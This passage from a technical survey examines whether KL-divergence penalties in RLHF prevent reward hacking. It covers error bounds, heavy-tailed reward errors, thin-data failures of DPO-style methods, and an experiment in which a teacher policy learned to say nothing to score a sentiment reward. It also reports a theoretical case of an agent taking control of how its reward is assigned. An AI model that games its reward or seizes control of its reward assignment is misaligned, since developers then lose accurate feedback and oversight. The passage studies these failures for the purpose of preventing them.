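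$$P(y\mid \text{pass},x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}},$$

which is the closed-form optimum of the penalised objective. Training moves the policy towards this posterior by reducing the KL divergence between the two, a procedure that statisticians call variational inference.

Drawing responses from the reference model and discarding those that fail the test produces the same distribution without any training. In the example with three responses, the shifted rewards are −2, −1 and 0. At beta 1, the filter keeps 14% of the plain answers, 37% of the good ones and every exploit. About 16% of all draws pass, of which 74% are plain, 20% good and 6% exploits, as in the earlier table.

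A filter can only remove responses, so the share of any one response can grow by at most one over the pass rate, a factor of 6.1 here. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this limit. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy's probability of giving any response is between exp(−1/β) and exp(1/β) times the reference model's. The limit holds however wrong the reward is, and it applies to groups of responses as well as single ones. Suppose that one in a million of the reference model's responses has a flaw that the reward model badly overrates. At a β of 0.11, the optimal policy gives such responses less than 1% of the time. At 0.05, the upper limit on the ratio is about 490 million, which is too high to rule out a policy that gives only flawed responses.

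This guarantee is strong, but it requires a bounded reward and a flaw that is rare in the reference model's answers. Developers can bound the reward by clipping or normalising the reward model's scores, although Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* that DPO has no such bound. Developers have less control over how rare the flaw is. Gibberish is extremely improbable under the reference model, but needlessly long answers are common. If 5% of the reference model's answers are padded and the reward model favours padding, the guarantee at a beta of 0.11 provides no protection.

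Korbak and colleagues also argue that the method works more because of the penalty than because of reward maximisation. Reinforcement learning without a divergence term makes language models degenerate, while methods that only minimise divergence from a target distribution, without reinforcement learning, give comparable results. They distinguish two ways training can fail: the target distribution may not capture what people want, or the policy may not approximate the target well. Reward hacking at the optimum is a failure of the target, and approximating the target more closely makes it worse.

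### What a small divergence guarantees

Whether or not training reached the optimum, a developer can also measure how far the trained policy has moved from the reference policy and work out what that distance implies about true reward. Let e be the proxy reward minus the true reward. The gain in true reward from training is the gain in proxy reward minus the rise in average e. If the rise in average e has a known limit, and the proxy gain exceeds it, then true reward has risen by at least the excess.

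Suppose first that the error spans a range B from its lowest value to its highest. The total variation distance between two models is half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities, or the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. Moving an amount v can change the average error by at most Bv. Pinsker's inequality limits v to the square root of KL/2, so

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e]\big|\le B\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

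If large errors are rare, a different bound can be tighter. An error is sub-Gaussian with scale s if its extremes are no more common than those of a bell curve with standard deviation s. Formally, with ē the average error under the reference model, the average of exp((e − ē)/c) under that model is at most exp(s²/(2c²)) for every non-zero c. The identity that gave the closed-form optimum also shows that no policy can score more than β log Z on the penalised objective. Putting e − ē in place of the reward and c in place of beta gives

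$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]-\bar e\;\le\;c\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\frac{s^2}{2c}.$$

This holds for every positive c. The right-hand side is smallest when c = s/√(2KL), where it equals s√(2KL). An error with range B has a scale of at most B/2, and substituting B/2 for s gives the first bound again.

| KL (nats) | Largest shift, error with range B | Largest shift, sub-Gaussian error with scale s |
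|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.1 B | 0.2 s |
| 0.5 | 0.5 B | 1.0 s |
| 2 | B | 2.0 s |
| 6 | no information | 3.5 s |
| 10 | no information | 4.5 s |

At a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, the average error can move by at most a tenth of its range. At 2 nats, the first bound reaches B, the whole range, so from there on it no longer limits the average error. The style policies of Ziegler and colleagues ended at 6 and 10 nats, both above that threshold.

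The second bound is still informative at those distances, but only if s is known, and samples from the reference model can give a poor estimate of it. Suppose an error equals B on one response in a billion and zero on all others. Its standard deviation is 0.00003 B, and a labeller who read a million responses would probably never see it. Its sub-Gaussian scale s is 0.155 B, about 5,000 times larger, because the definition covers even the rarest responses. A policy 10 nats from the reference model could give that one response 52% of the time, and a policy 6 nats away could give it 32% of the time. These are worst cases, in which the policy's entire divergence comes from giving that response more often.

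A small divergence also does not guarantee that training helps. In the three-response example, the error is 3 for the exploit and 0 otherwise, so B is 3. At beta 1 the divergence is 0.12 nats, and under the first bound the average error could rise by as much as 0.75. The proxy gain is 0.21, which is too small to prove that the true reward improved, although it did. A larger beta would not fix this, because for small movements the proxy gain and the bound both shrink in proportion to the square root of KL.

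A more useful guarantee comes from asking what a very heavily penalised policy does. For large beta, training changes the average true reward by approximately

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(r_{\text{proxy}},\,r_{\text{true}}\big),$$

the covariance of the two rewards over the reference model's own responses. If they are positively correlated there, a heavy enough penalty makes training beneficial, even if the reward model is badly wrong about rare responses. A developer can check the correlation by asking people to judge a sample from the reference model. In the example the covariance is 0.061, so the formula predicts a gain of 0.061 at beta 1, and the actual gain is 0.060. At beta 0.5 it predicts a gain of 0.12, but the true reward falls by 0.02. This is probably the best-founded part of the case for KL, but it does not show how heavy the penalty has to be.

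For policies several nats from the reference model, defenders have two arguments, and both depend mainly on the error being light-tailed. The first uses a finding by Bai and colleagues, cited by Korbak and colleagues, that the average proxy reward rises roughly linearly with the square root of KL during training. The sub-Gaussian bound on the error grows at the same rate, so if the proxy reward climbs by more than √2·s for each unit of √KL, the true reward must keep rising at any distance. The second is a theorem that gives a related assurance when the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality.

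### Learning from fewer labels

Some errors in the reward exist only because labels are scarce, and here the KL penalty has a proven statistical advantage. When the goal is reward alone, the number of labelled responses a learner needs to bring its policy within ε of the best one grows as 1/ε², so halving the shortfall takes four times as much data. In a 2024 paper, Zhao and colleagues proved that with a KL penalty the number grows only as 1/ε once ε is small, so halving the shortfall takes twice as much. They also proved a matching lower bound.

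A policy's shortfall on the penalised objective equals β·KL(π‖π*), where π* is the policy that maximises that objective. If the estimated rewards are wrong by a typical amount δ, the log-probabilities of the resulting policy are wrong by about δ/β. KL is zero at its minimum and grows with the square of small errors, so the shortfall is about δ²/(2β). With n labels, δ shrinks as 1/√n, so the shortfall shrinks as 1/n. Without a penalty, the policy always picks the response with the highest estimated reward, and an error of δ can cause a shortfall proportional to δ.

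The method collects ratings in two rounds. The first round uses responses from the reference model. The learner fits a reward to these ratings, computes the policy that is optimal under the penalty, draws the second round of responses from that policy, and then refits the reward to all the data. The proof requires the data to cover the possible responses well. If preference pairs replace ratings, the number of labels required is also multiplied by a factor exponential in the largest possible reward. This factor is about 22,000 if rewards run from 0 to 10.

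Later work required less coverage. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) obtains the 1/ε rate from a fixed dataset that covers only the responses of the best penalised policy. Its learner is pessimistic, meaning that it lowers its reward estimates for responses whose reward is uncertain because the data contain few similar ones. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) gives upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors for a simplified problem with a finite list of responses. The shortfall shrinks as 1/n under a strong penalty but only as 1/√n under a weak one, the same rate as with no penalty.

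The pessimism matters here because ordinary KL training lacks this second safeguard. Wu and colleagues showed that a learner can use its estimated rewards without pessimism, since the penalty already limits the density ratios. However, their guarantee includes a factor of exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at a β of 0.1. KL alone is therefore enough in principle, but the guarantee may require an impractical amount of data at the β values developers often use.

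The pattern is similar when the learner gathers labels as it goes. In this setting, theorists measure regret, the total shortfall over T rounds. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sought an advantage for KL without added assumptions about coverage, using a learner that favours uncertain responses to learn about them. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) found that regret grows with the logarithm of T under a strong penalty, but with the square root of T under a weak one.

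All these fast rates concern the penalised objective, not true reward alone. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, makes the difference precise for tasks with several steps, where the number of samples needed is proportional to

$$\frac{K H^3}{\varepsilon\,\max\{\varepsilon,\beta\}},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors and a smaller term. K is the number of combinations of situation and action, and H is the effective number of steps. The rate is fast only when ε is smaller than beta. A developer who wants the highest reward and uses the penalty only as an aid must make beta roughly as small as ε, or smaller, and the 1/ε² rate returns. At the other extreme, a very large beta makes the reference model itself nearly optimal, so no data are necessary. Liu proves that its shortfall is at most H³/(8β).

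A policy can maximise the penalised objective and still earn a low true reward. In the worked example, if the reward model scored all three responses correctly, the optimum at beta 1 would have no shortfall on the penalised objective, but its true reward would be 0.21, while the good answer alone has a true reward of 1.

The proofs also assume that the reward model can represent the true reward, and that the labels reflect that reward apart from random noise. Under those conditions, more data removes the errors. But if labellers consistently prefer long answers, more labels reinforce the same error in the reward model. These results therefore support the view that a KL penalty protects well against errors from scarce data, but they don't show how well it protects against a biased reward.

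### An entropy bonus without a reference model

Experiments can test whether the reference model itself provides the protection. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) removed it from the objective. They replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus scaled by response length, which encouraged varied text but did not tie the policy to its starting point.

Pythia models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters were trained to summarise Reddit posts with RLOO, an online reinforcement learning algorithm. GPT-4o-mini compared their summaries with reference summaries from the dataset. The models won 30–35% of these comparisons before reinforcement learning and about 50–55% after well-behaved runs with a KL penalty.

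| Model | Objective | Learning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Entropy bonus | 10⁻⁶ | Over-optimised at every bonus weight |
| 1B | Entropy bonus | 10⁻⁷ | More stable, with reasonably strong results |
| 1B | Neither bonus nor penalty | 10⁻⁷ | Win rate of about 50% |
| 2.8B | Entropy bonus | 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Every run worse than the starting model |
| 2.8B | KL penalty | 10⁻⁶ | Strong results |

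With the larger model, the KL penalty gave good results at a learning rate 10 to 20 times higher than those at which the entropy bonus failed, over the same number of training steps. Çağatan and Akgün also tried limiting the size of each policy update much more strictly, by reducing the algorithm's clipping parameter from 0.2 to as little as 0.0001, but the models still over-optimised.

The entropy bonus rewarded over-optimisation, because entropy rose in the runs that over-optimised and fell in the ones that went well. Ziegler and colleagues had seen the same weakness when they tried an entropy bonus alone.

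The smaller model's results are weaker evidence that the reference model provides the protection. At the low learning rate, that model did about as well with no bonus and no penalty, so slow training alone accounts for most of its improvement. The two models ended their entropy-bonus runs at almost the same KL divergence from the reference model, yet only the larger one collapsed. The experiments cover two small models and one task, and the judge was another language model.

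The study also includes a KL-penalised run that over-optimised and differed from the successful run only in the penalty weight. Çağatan and Akgün report that small changes in this weight can have large effects, and that each model needs its own setting even when the data are the same.

### Choosing beta

Defenders of the KL penalty concede that the mathematics does not determine beta. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their Bayesian reading offers little guidance on settings such as beta. The error bounds do not determine it either, because they contain B or s, and estimating those requires knowledge of the true reward, including on responses that the reference model almost never gives. In the sample-efficiency theorems, beta is given as part of the objective.

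Proxy reward cannot guide the choice, because it keeps rising after true reward has peaked, as it did in the worked example. Proxy reward at a given KL divergence is no better a guide. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports evidence that an explicit KL penalty yields more proxy reward at the same KL divergence, but no more true reward.

In practice a developer has to train with several values of beta, or save the policy at several points in one run, and ask people or some other trusted judge to compare the results. The comparison must be separate from the reward model, or it will share that model's errors. The developer also has to repeat it for each new model, and it is only as reliable as the judges' ability to recognise a bad response.

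## The case that no penalty on distance is enough

A divergence penalty does not depend on how wrong the reward model is about a response, or on how many labels the score is based on. Three papers from 2024 prove that such a penalty can fail. One concerns rare but enormous errors in the reward, another concerns chance errors where labels are scarce, and the third concerns a reference model that only roughly copies the behaviour people trust. The proofs rest on different assumptions, so a good reply to one does not answer the others.

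### Rare but enormous errors

The guarantees for KL at distances of several nats assumed that large errors are very rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out what happens without that assumption. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. Let F̄(t) be the probability that a response from the reference model scores above t. The scores are heavy-tailed if this probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential, which means that

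$$e^{at}\,\bar F(t)\to\infty\quad\text{for every } a>0.$$

A bell curve is light-tailed. A distribution with F̄(t) = 1/t² is heavy-tailed, because raising the threshold t tenfold makes scores above it only a hundred times rarer.

Their first theorem is that, if the scores are heavy-tailed, some distribution has an average score as high as you like and a KL divergence as small as you like. To construct it, pick a high score t and scale up the probability of every response that scores above t until together they make up a share c/t of the total. Each of these responses is worth at least t, so they add at least c to the average. The cost is roughly

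$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}.$$

As t rises, the policy gives these responses less often, but each is rarer under the reference model and so has a larger log density ratio. With a heavy tail, that log ratio grows more slowly than t, so the divergence penalty approaches zero.

A policy could raise the average score by 10 if one in every 1,000 of its answers scored 10,000. If the reference model's scores exceed t with probability 1/t², it gives such answers with probability 10⁻⁸. The policy gives them 100,000 times as often, and the logarithm of that ratio is 11.5. Because this applies to only one answer in 1,000, the KL divergence is about 0.01 nats. If the tail is instead exponential, e⁻ᵗ, the log ratio is close to 10,000 and the KL divergence is about 10 nats.

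| Score of the responses used | Share needed | KL, tail 1/t² | KL, tail e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With the exponential tail, using more extreme responses does not reduce the KL needed to raise the average score. If the scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, any policy that raises the average by 10 has a KL of at least 7.6 nats. This illustrates the second theorem, which states that with light tails a limit on KL also limits the average score, and that the gain goes to zero as KL does. The sub-Gaussian bound on the error is a more precise version for a narrower class of distributions.

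The third theorem extends the first to language models. A language model builds a text by appending tokens, and the reward depends only on the finished text. Any distribution over finished texts therefore corresponds to a policy, which picks each next token with the probability that the distribution implies. If a policy changes each text's probability under the reference model by a factor that depends only on the text's score, the divergence between the policy and the reference model equals the divergence between their score distributions. So when the reward is heavy-tailed, some policy has an enormous proxy reward but is almost indistinguishable from the reference model. If true quality is light-tailed, then by the second theorem the policy's true quality is almost the same as the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

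The closed-form optimum also does not exist when the reward is heavy-tailed. Its normalising total Z(x) is the reference model's average of exp(r/β). This average is then infinite for every β, so the penalised objective has no maximum, however strong the penalty.

These theorems show that bad policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think that in ordinary penalised training the reward and the divergence are more likely to grow together, which might allow true quality to rise. They worry more about developers who hold KL at a target value, as Ziegler and colleagues did. For example, a policy might have three settings: the quality of its normal answers, how often it hacks the reward, and how extreme each hack is. At a fixed KL, making the hacks more extreme requires either making them rarer or lowering the quality of normal answers. Once hacks supply most of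 the average score, lowering that quality barely reduces the score, so quality falls before the hacks become rarer.

### When light tails are enough

*Catastrophic Goodhart* also contains a positive result. If the error and the true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then the true quality of the optimal policy grows without limit as β goes to zero. The proof in the appendix appears to assume this conclusion in one of its steps, but a direct argument works if both tails are thinner than every exponential. The optimum multiplies each response's probability by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) times exp(X/β). If V and X are independent under the reference model, the two factors act separately, so the policy favours quality as strongly as it would with a perfect reward, even though it also favours larger errors.

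Independence between error and quality is a strong assumption. In the worked example with three responses, the exploit had both the largest error and the lowest quality, and true reward collapsed although no score was higher than 2. A milder condition, that errors average zero at every level of quality, is not sufficient. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The reward model makes errors only on responses whose quality is within 1 of the average, and those errors follow a wider bell curve that averages zero. The highest scores then come almost entirely from these responses when they have large positive errors, so the quality of the top scorers cannot rise above 1 in the limit.

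Tails matter in the same way if a developer uses no penalty and keeps only responses that score above a threshold. If errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the kept responses falls back to the reference model's average as the threshold rises, because a very high score nearly always comes from one extreme error. If the independent errors are sufficiently light-tailed, average quality instead rises without limit.

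### Whether real reward models have heavy tails

Defenders of KL can point to the same paper's tests of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha, both small by 2026 standards. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores looked roughly like a bell curve, and so did Starling's scores on the Llama texts. An outlier made the shape of Starling's scores on random tokens ambiguous.

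Sampling reveals little about the far tail, so the team also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling rated as highly as possible. The highest-rated sequence it found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the Llama model. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would be 13 nats from the Llama model, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. The sequence was far too improbable, and its reward far too low, for a policy to use it to raise average reward much while staying close to the Llama model.

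The search covered only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The tests also measured the reward, not the error, although a light-tailed reward makes a heavy-tailed error unlikely. A reward over a finite set of texts has a maximum, so it cannot strictly be heavy-tailed, but its scores can still behave like a heavy tail over the range that training can reach, which is what matters in practice. In these models they did not appear to. Gao and colleagues had nevertheless measured over-optimisation in their own reward models. Kwa and colleagues attribute this to dependence between error and quality, but allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

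A developer can also rule out heavy tails by clipping the reward to a fixed range. This prevents the catastrophic version of the problem, but not the milder one in the worked example. Clipping also distorts the task if true rewards are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose reward would no longer depend on the size of gains or losses beyond the limit.

Replacing KL with chi-squared is another possible remedy. Kwa and colleagues leave open whether a different penalty would cope with heavy tails, but a short deduction from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives part of the answer. If the error e has a finite standard deviation under the reference model, then

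$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e]\;\le\;\mathrm{sd}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(e)\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

A small chi-squared divergence therefore guarantees a small shift in the average error, even for many heavy-tailed errors. A tail of 1/t² is the borderline case, where the standard deviation only just becomes infinite. The policies in the table for that tail all have a chi-squared divergence of about 100, so choosing more extreme responses no longer reduces the divergence. Doing so increases it with a tail of 1/t³ and reduces it with a tail of 1/t¹·⁵, as happens under KL.

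A chi-squared penalty thus fixes most of the problem that heavy-tailed errors cause. It helps less with errors that are common among the reference model's own responses, such as a preference for length. These make the standard deviation of the error large, and a policy can exploit them without a large density ratio.

### Chance errors where data are thin

A reward can also be wrong because a labeller made an unlucky choice and no other data corrected it. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, studied this for methods that learn from a fixed set of preference pairs, and distinguished two failures. In Type I reward hacking, a poor response with few labels looks better than it is, and the policy learns to give it. In Type II reward hacking, a good response with few labels looks worse than it is, and the policy unlearns it. Type II uses the term more broadly than usual, since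 the policy loses a good response without gaining an exploit.

The proof of Type I uses examples with only three responses. In one, A and B are good, each with a true reward of 1, and C is bad, with a true reward of 0. The reference model already does well, giving A and B 42% of the time each and C 16%. The dataset has N comparisons, nearly all between A and B. Each comparison has a 1/N chance of being between A and C, so the dataset contains one such comparison on average.

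The chance of exactly one such comparison is at least 1/e, or 37%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 1 gives C a 27% chance of winning that comparison. So there is about a 10% chance that the only evidence about C is a single label in its favour.

DPO treats this label as certain, so its loss on the pair keeps falling as the odds of C against A rise, whatever the value of beta. The proof restricts the policy so that no response can be more than e (2.7) times as likely as another, and it gives the learner the correct settings for A and B. DPO still raises the probability of C as far as the restriction allows, which makes all three responses equally likely and lowers the true reward from 0.84 to 0.67.

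In this example, the KL divergence from the reference model is only 0.10 nats and the chi-squared divergence is only 0.24. By Pinsker's inequality, the true reward can change by at most 0.22 at that KL divergence, and it fell by 0.18. The result is consistent with the guarantees for KL, but it shows that the true reward can fall substantially even at a short distance from the reference model.

The proposition also covers SimPO, which has no reference model, and chi-PO, a version of DPO whose penalty adds chi-squared to KL. The proof for chi-PO requires a beta of 1/3 or less. IPO, the variant of DPO with a squared loss, fails in a milder example that starts from equal probabilities. Training raises the true reward from 0.33 to 0.42, when 0.58 was possible.

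The proposition on Type II covers the opposite case. The reference model gives the one good response 58% of the time, the best the restricted policy can do, and each of two worthless responses 21% of the time. Again there is about a 10% chance that the dataset contains one comparison with the good response and that the good response loses. When this happens, DPO, SimPO and chi-PO with a beta of up to 1 all make the three responses equally likely, and true reward falls from 0.58 to 0.33. With IPO, it falls by at least 0.12 if the penalty weight is no more than 1. DPO+SFT, a common remedy that also trains the model to imitate the preferred responses, does not help here. The trained policies are at most 0.12 nats from the reference model.

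### What the thin-data examples leave open

Rashidinejad and Tian point out that their result does not contradict an earlier proof that chi-PO resists over-optimisation, because that proof assumes that the preference data come from the reference model. In the Type I example with A, B and C, the reference model gives C 16% of the time, so under that assumption about 26% of the comparisons would set C against A or B. A dataset of 1,000 pairs would contain about 260 such comparisons instead of one. Rashidinejad and Tian consider the assumption too restrictive because developers often reuse preference data collected from other models.

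The construction also makes C rarer as the dataset grows, so the expected number of comparisons with C never exceeds one. If the pattern of data collection were fixed, more labels would eventually correct the mistake. A language model also shares its parameters across prompts, so what it learns elsewhere affects how it treats C. The construction lacks this protection because its three responses are unrelated.

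Another reply is that a separate reward model can bound the reward. DPO fails in the example at every beta because a single label can imply an unlimited reward. If a reward model's scores stay between 0 and 1, the exp(1/β) limit on density ratios applies. DPO raises the probability of C by a factor of 2.1 in the example, whereas training on the bounded reward with a beta of 2 could raise it by a factor of at most 1.65. However, a beta that large relative to the range of rewards also limits how much the policy can learn from good labels.

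### Trusting labels according to the data

The remedy that Rashidinejad and Tian propose has two parts. The first, which they call POWER, trains the policy against the least favourable reward that still fits the data reasonably well:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{r}\;\Big\{\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}(r)+\eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r]+\beta H_w(\pi)\Big)\Big\}.$$

Here L_BT is the Bradley-Terry loss, which is low when r fits the labels. The comparison policy π′ usually stands for the preferred responses in the dataset, and η is a weight. The inner minimisation lowers the reward of whatever the policy likes to say, but it cannot lower the reward much where many labels support it. This is a form of pessimism. The last term is a weighted entropy,

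$$H_w(\pi)=-\sum_y w(y)\,\pi(y\mid x)\log\pi(y\mid x),$$

with weights that Rashidinejad and Tian set to one over the length of the response. The objective contains no reference model. Its loss for preference pairs compares length-averaged log-probabilities and adds a term that imitates the preferred responses.

POWER is guaranteed to do about as well as the best policy the data cover, with a shortfall that shrinks as 1/√N. In the Type I examples, it recovers the best restricted policy once the imitation term has enough weight. In the Type II example, it fails like the other methods because it does not use the starting model.

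The second part, dynamic labels, deals with that. Each label starts at 1, and after each training step it moves a little towards the value at which the pair would stop changing the policy:

$$l_{t+1}=(1-\gamma)\,l_t+\gamma\,\bar l_t.$$

If a pair is rare in the data, the policy updates slowly on it and the label settles first, so the policy's preference between the two responses stays close to where it began. If a pair is common, the policy learns the preference before the label can weaken it. Rashidinejad and Tian prove both statements for a simplified setting, where γ controls how much data a pair needs before the policy learns its preference.

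The combined method, POWER-DL, therefore still keeps the policy near its starting point, but only where the data are thin, whereas a divergence penalty holds it back even where thousands of labels support a change. Rashidinejad and Tian prove their results for the two parts separately and leave a joint analysis to future work. When they train language models, they have only one label per pair from which to estimate how often people prefer one response to the other, so the theory's distinction between rare and common pairs applies only loosely.

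### How POWER-DL performed

The experiments used Llama-3-8B models in four settings. In the two "base" settings, the preference data came from existing datasets, HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs) and UltraFeedback (about 61,000 pairs). The UltraFeedback setting follows the Zephyr training recipe. In the two "instruct" settings, the starting model wrote several responses to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares each answer with one from GPT-4-Turbo, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

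| Method | HelpSteer2 base | HelpSteer2 instruct | Zephyr base | Zephyr instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AlpacaEval 2 (%)** | | | | |
| Starting model | 8.0 | 33.4 | 4.8 | 33.4 |
| DPO | 18.5 | 40.9 | 22.5 | 44.2 |
| Chi-PO | 11.1 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 44.3 |
| SimPO | 25.4 | 43.2 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| POWER-DL | 31.5 | 47.2 | 27.0 | 49.0 |
| **GSM8K (%)** | | | | |
| Starting model | 37.1 | 75.3 | 47.3 | 75.3 |
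| DPO | 32.5 | 76.4 | 52.8 | 75.7 |
| Chi-PO | 41.7 | 75.2 | 54.8 | 76.8 |
| SimPO | 23.4 | 74.3 | 42.8 | 72.4 |
| POWER-DL | 36.5 | 76.3 | 54.4 | 76.2 |

POWER-DL had the highest AlpacaEval score in all four settings, 4.5 to 13 points above DPO. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, it led in three settings and came second to chi-PO in the fourth, with 34.8% against 35.8%. Without dynamic labels, POWER scored 2 to 4 points lower on AlpacaEval.

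Rashidinejad and Tian treat a good score on following instructions, without a loss on other tasks, as evidence that a method resists reward hacking. By that standard, SimPO's fall of almost 14 points on GSM8K is the clearest sign of reward hacking in the table. POWER-DL kept its maths accuracy within a point of the starting model's or improved it, but chi-PO scored higher on GSM8K in three of the four settings. These differences are mostly small, and the published tables contain some suspicious repetitions. In the Zephyr base setting, POWER-DL and the rival method ROPO have identical scores on all eight tasks, and DPO and SimPO have identical scores on seven.

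Chi-PO's results fit the reply about where the data come from. It trailed DPO on AlpacaEval by 7 and 9 points when the preference data came from other models, and matched or slightly beat DPO when the starting model wrote the responses. However, the starting models were also much weaker in the base settings, where Chi-PO trailed, and a strong penalty that ties a policy to a weak model would lower its score even with perfect labels. The experiments do not separate these explanations.

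### A reference model that imitates imperfectly

Even with a fixed reward and plenty of labels, the penalty can fail because it keeps the policy close to the reference model, not to the people that model imitates. Developers trust the reference model because it imitates people, but it does so only approximately. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, asked whether a policy close to the reference model must also be close to those people.

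A policy close to the imitator need not be close to people, because KL divergences do not add up as ordinary distances do. Suppose people never take some action, and the imitator takes it once in 1,000 times. The divergence from people to the imitator is only 0.001 nats. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from people, since it sometimes does what they never do. Training on human text penalises an imitator heavily for ruling out things that people write, but very little for leaving a small probability on things they never would.

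Cohen and colleagues argue that a careful imitator must leave such probabilities, especially for simple behaviour in new situations. They model an ideal imitator as Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that could be generating the data. It gives a program n bits long a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ and then updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

Any program that predicts human behaviour well can be altered by adding the instruction "once event E happens, switch to policy P". If E has never happened, the two programs have made identical predictions, so past data cannot distinguish them. If the instruction is Δ bits long, the imitator gives the altered program 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original, and therefore gives policy P a probability of roughly 2^(−Δ) after E happens. An agent that follows P from then on has a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 0.69 nats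 per bit of the instruction, or 14 nats if it takes 20 bits.

P could be a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. Such a policy has a short description, "search for actions that maximise this reward", if the reward is simple to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that there is always a policy with near-maximal expected reward whose divergence from the imitator has a bound that depends only on the description lengths of the reward, the event and one further number, plus a small constant. The bound does not depend on how trustworthy the people were, or on how long the agent goes on acting, because switching to this policy adds to the divergence only once.

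More training data helps little. As data accumulate, the simplest events will already have happened, so an agent must wait for a more complicated new one. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

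The theorem is worrying only if near-maximal reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues consider a capable agent that could secure maximal reward by taking control of how people assign it. They also acknowledge that nobody can run Solomonoff induction and that real language models are not ideal Bayesian imitators. The theorem shows that better prediction alone would not make the reference model safe, but not how large the problem is in any existing model.

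### The silent teacher

To look for the same effect in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a policy to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, a language model without preference training, played the student and also served as the reference model for the teacher. The reward was a sentiment classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

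The team first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but had trouble tuning it. Once the policy found a rewarding strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and a penalty heavy enough to prevent this stopped the policy from learning. They instead built a policy that could not exceed a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation. They kept three runs at each budget, after discarding a fourth 10-nat run that had earned much less reward.

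With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the policy playing the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student earned a neutral score of 0.5, and mutual silence was a reliable way to get that score. The policy used much of its budget on the first few empty turns. After that, Mixtral also predicted more silence, so further empty turns added almost no divergence. The policy also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. A budget of 10 nats was too small for that switch or for guaranteed silence, but the policy used nearly all of it to make silence more likely.

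| Comparison, judged by GPT-3.5-turbo | Share in which the first teacher was better |
|---|---|
| Reference model against 10-nat policy | 84.7% |
| Reference model against 20-nat policy | 88.7% |
| 10-nat policy against 20-nat policy | 82.3% |

If a policy always behaves in a certain way and diverges from the reference model by 10 nats, the reference model must show that behaviour in at least one in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly say nothing to a student who has just written "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the policy is further from real conversations than from the reference model that imitates them.

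Longer episodes with the same total KL budget had a lower average KL per token, but empty turns were about as frequent as in shorter episodes under the 10-nat limit and more frequent under the 20-nat limit. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to monitor the total divergence over a conversation rather than the divergence per token.

The experiment shows clearly that a one-off divergence can redirect a language model for a long time. It is weaker evidence that faulty imitation was to blame, because the reward was crude and a policy kept within 20 nats of a perfect imitation of human teachers might also have behaved unpleasantly. The team did not verify one step in the theory, that silence was simple because it was optimal, and trained only a few policies.

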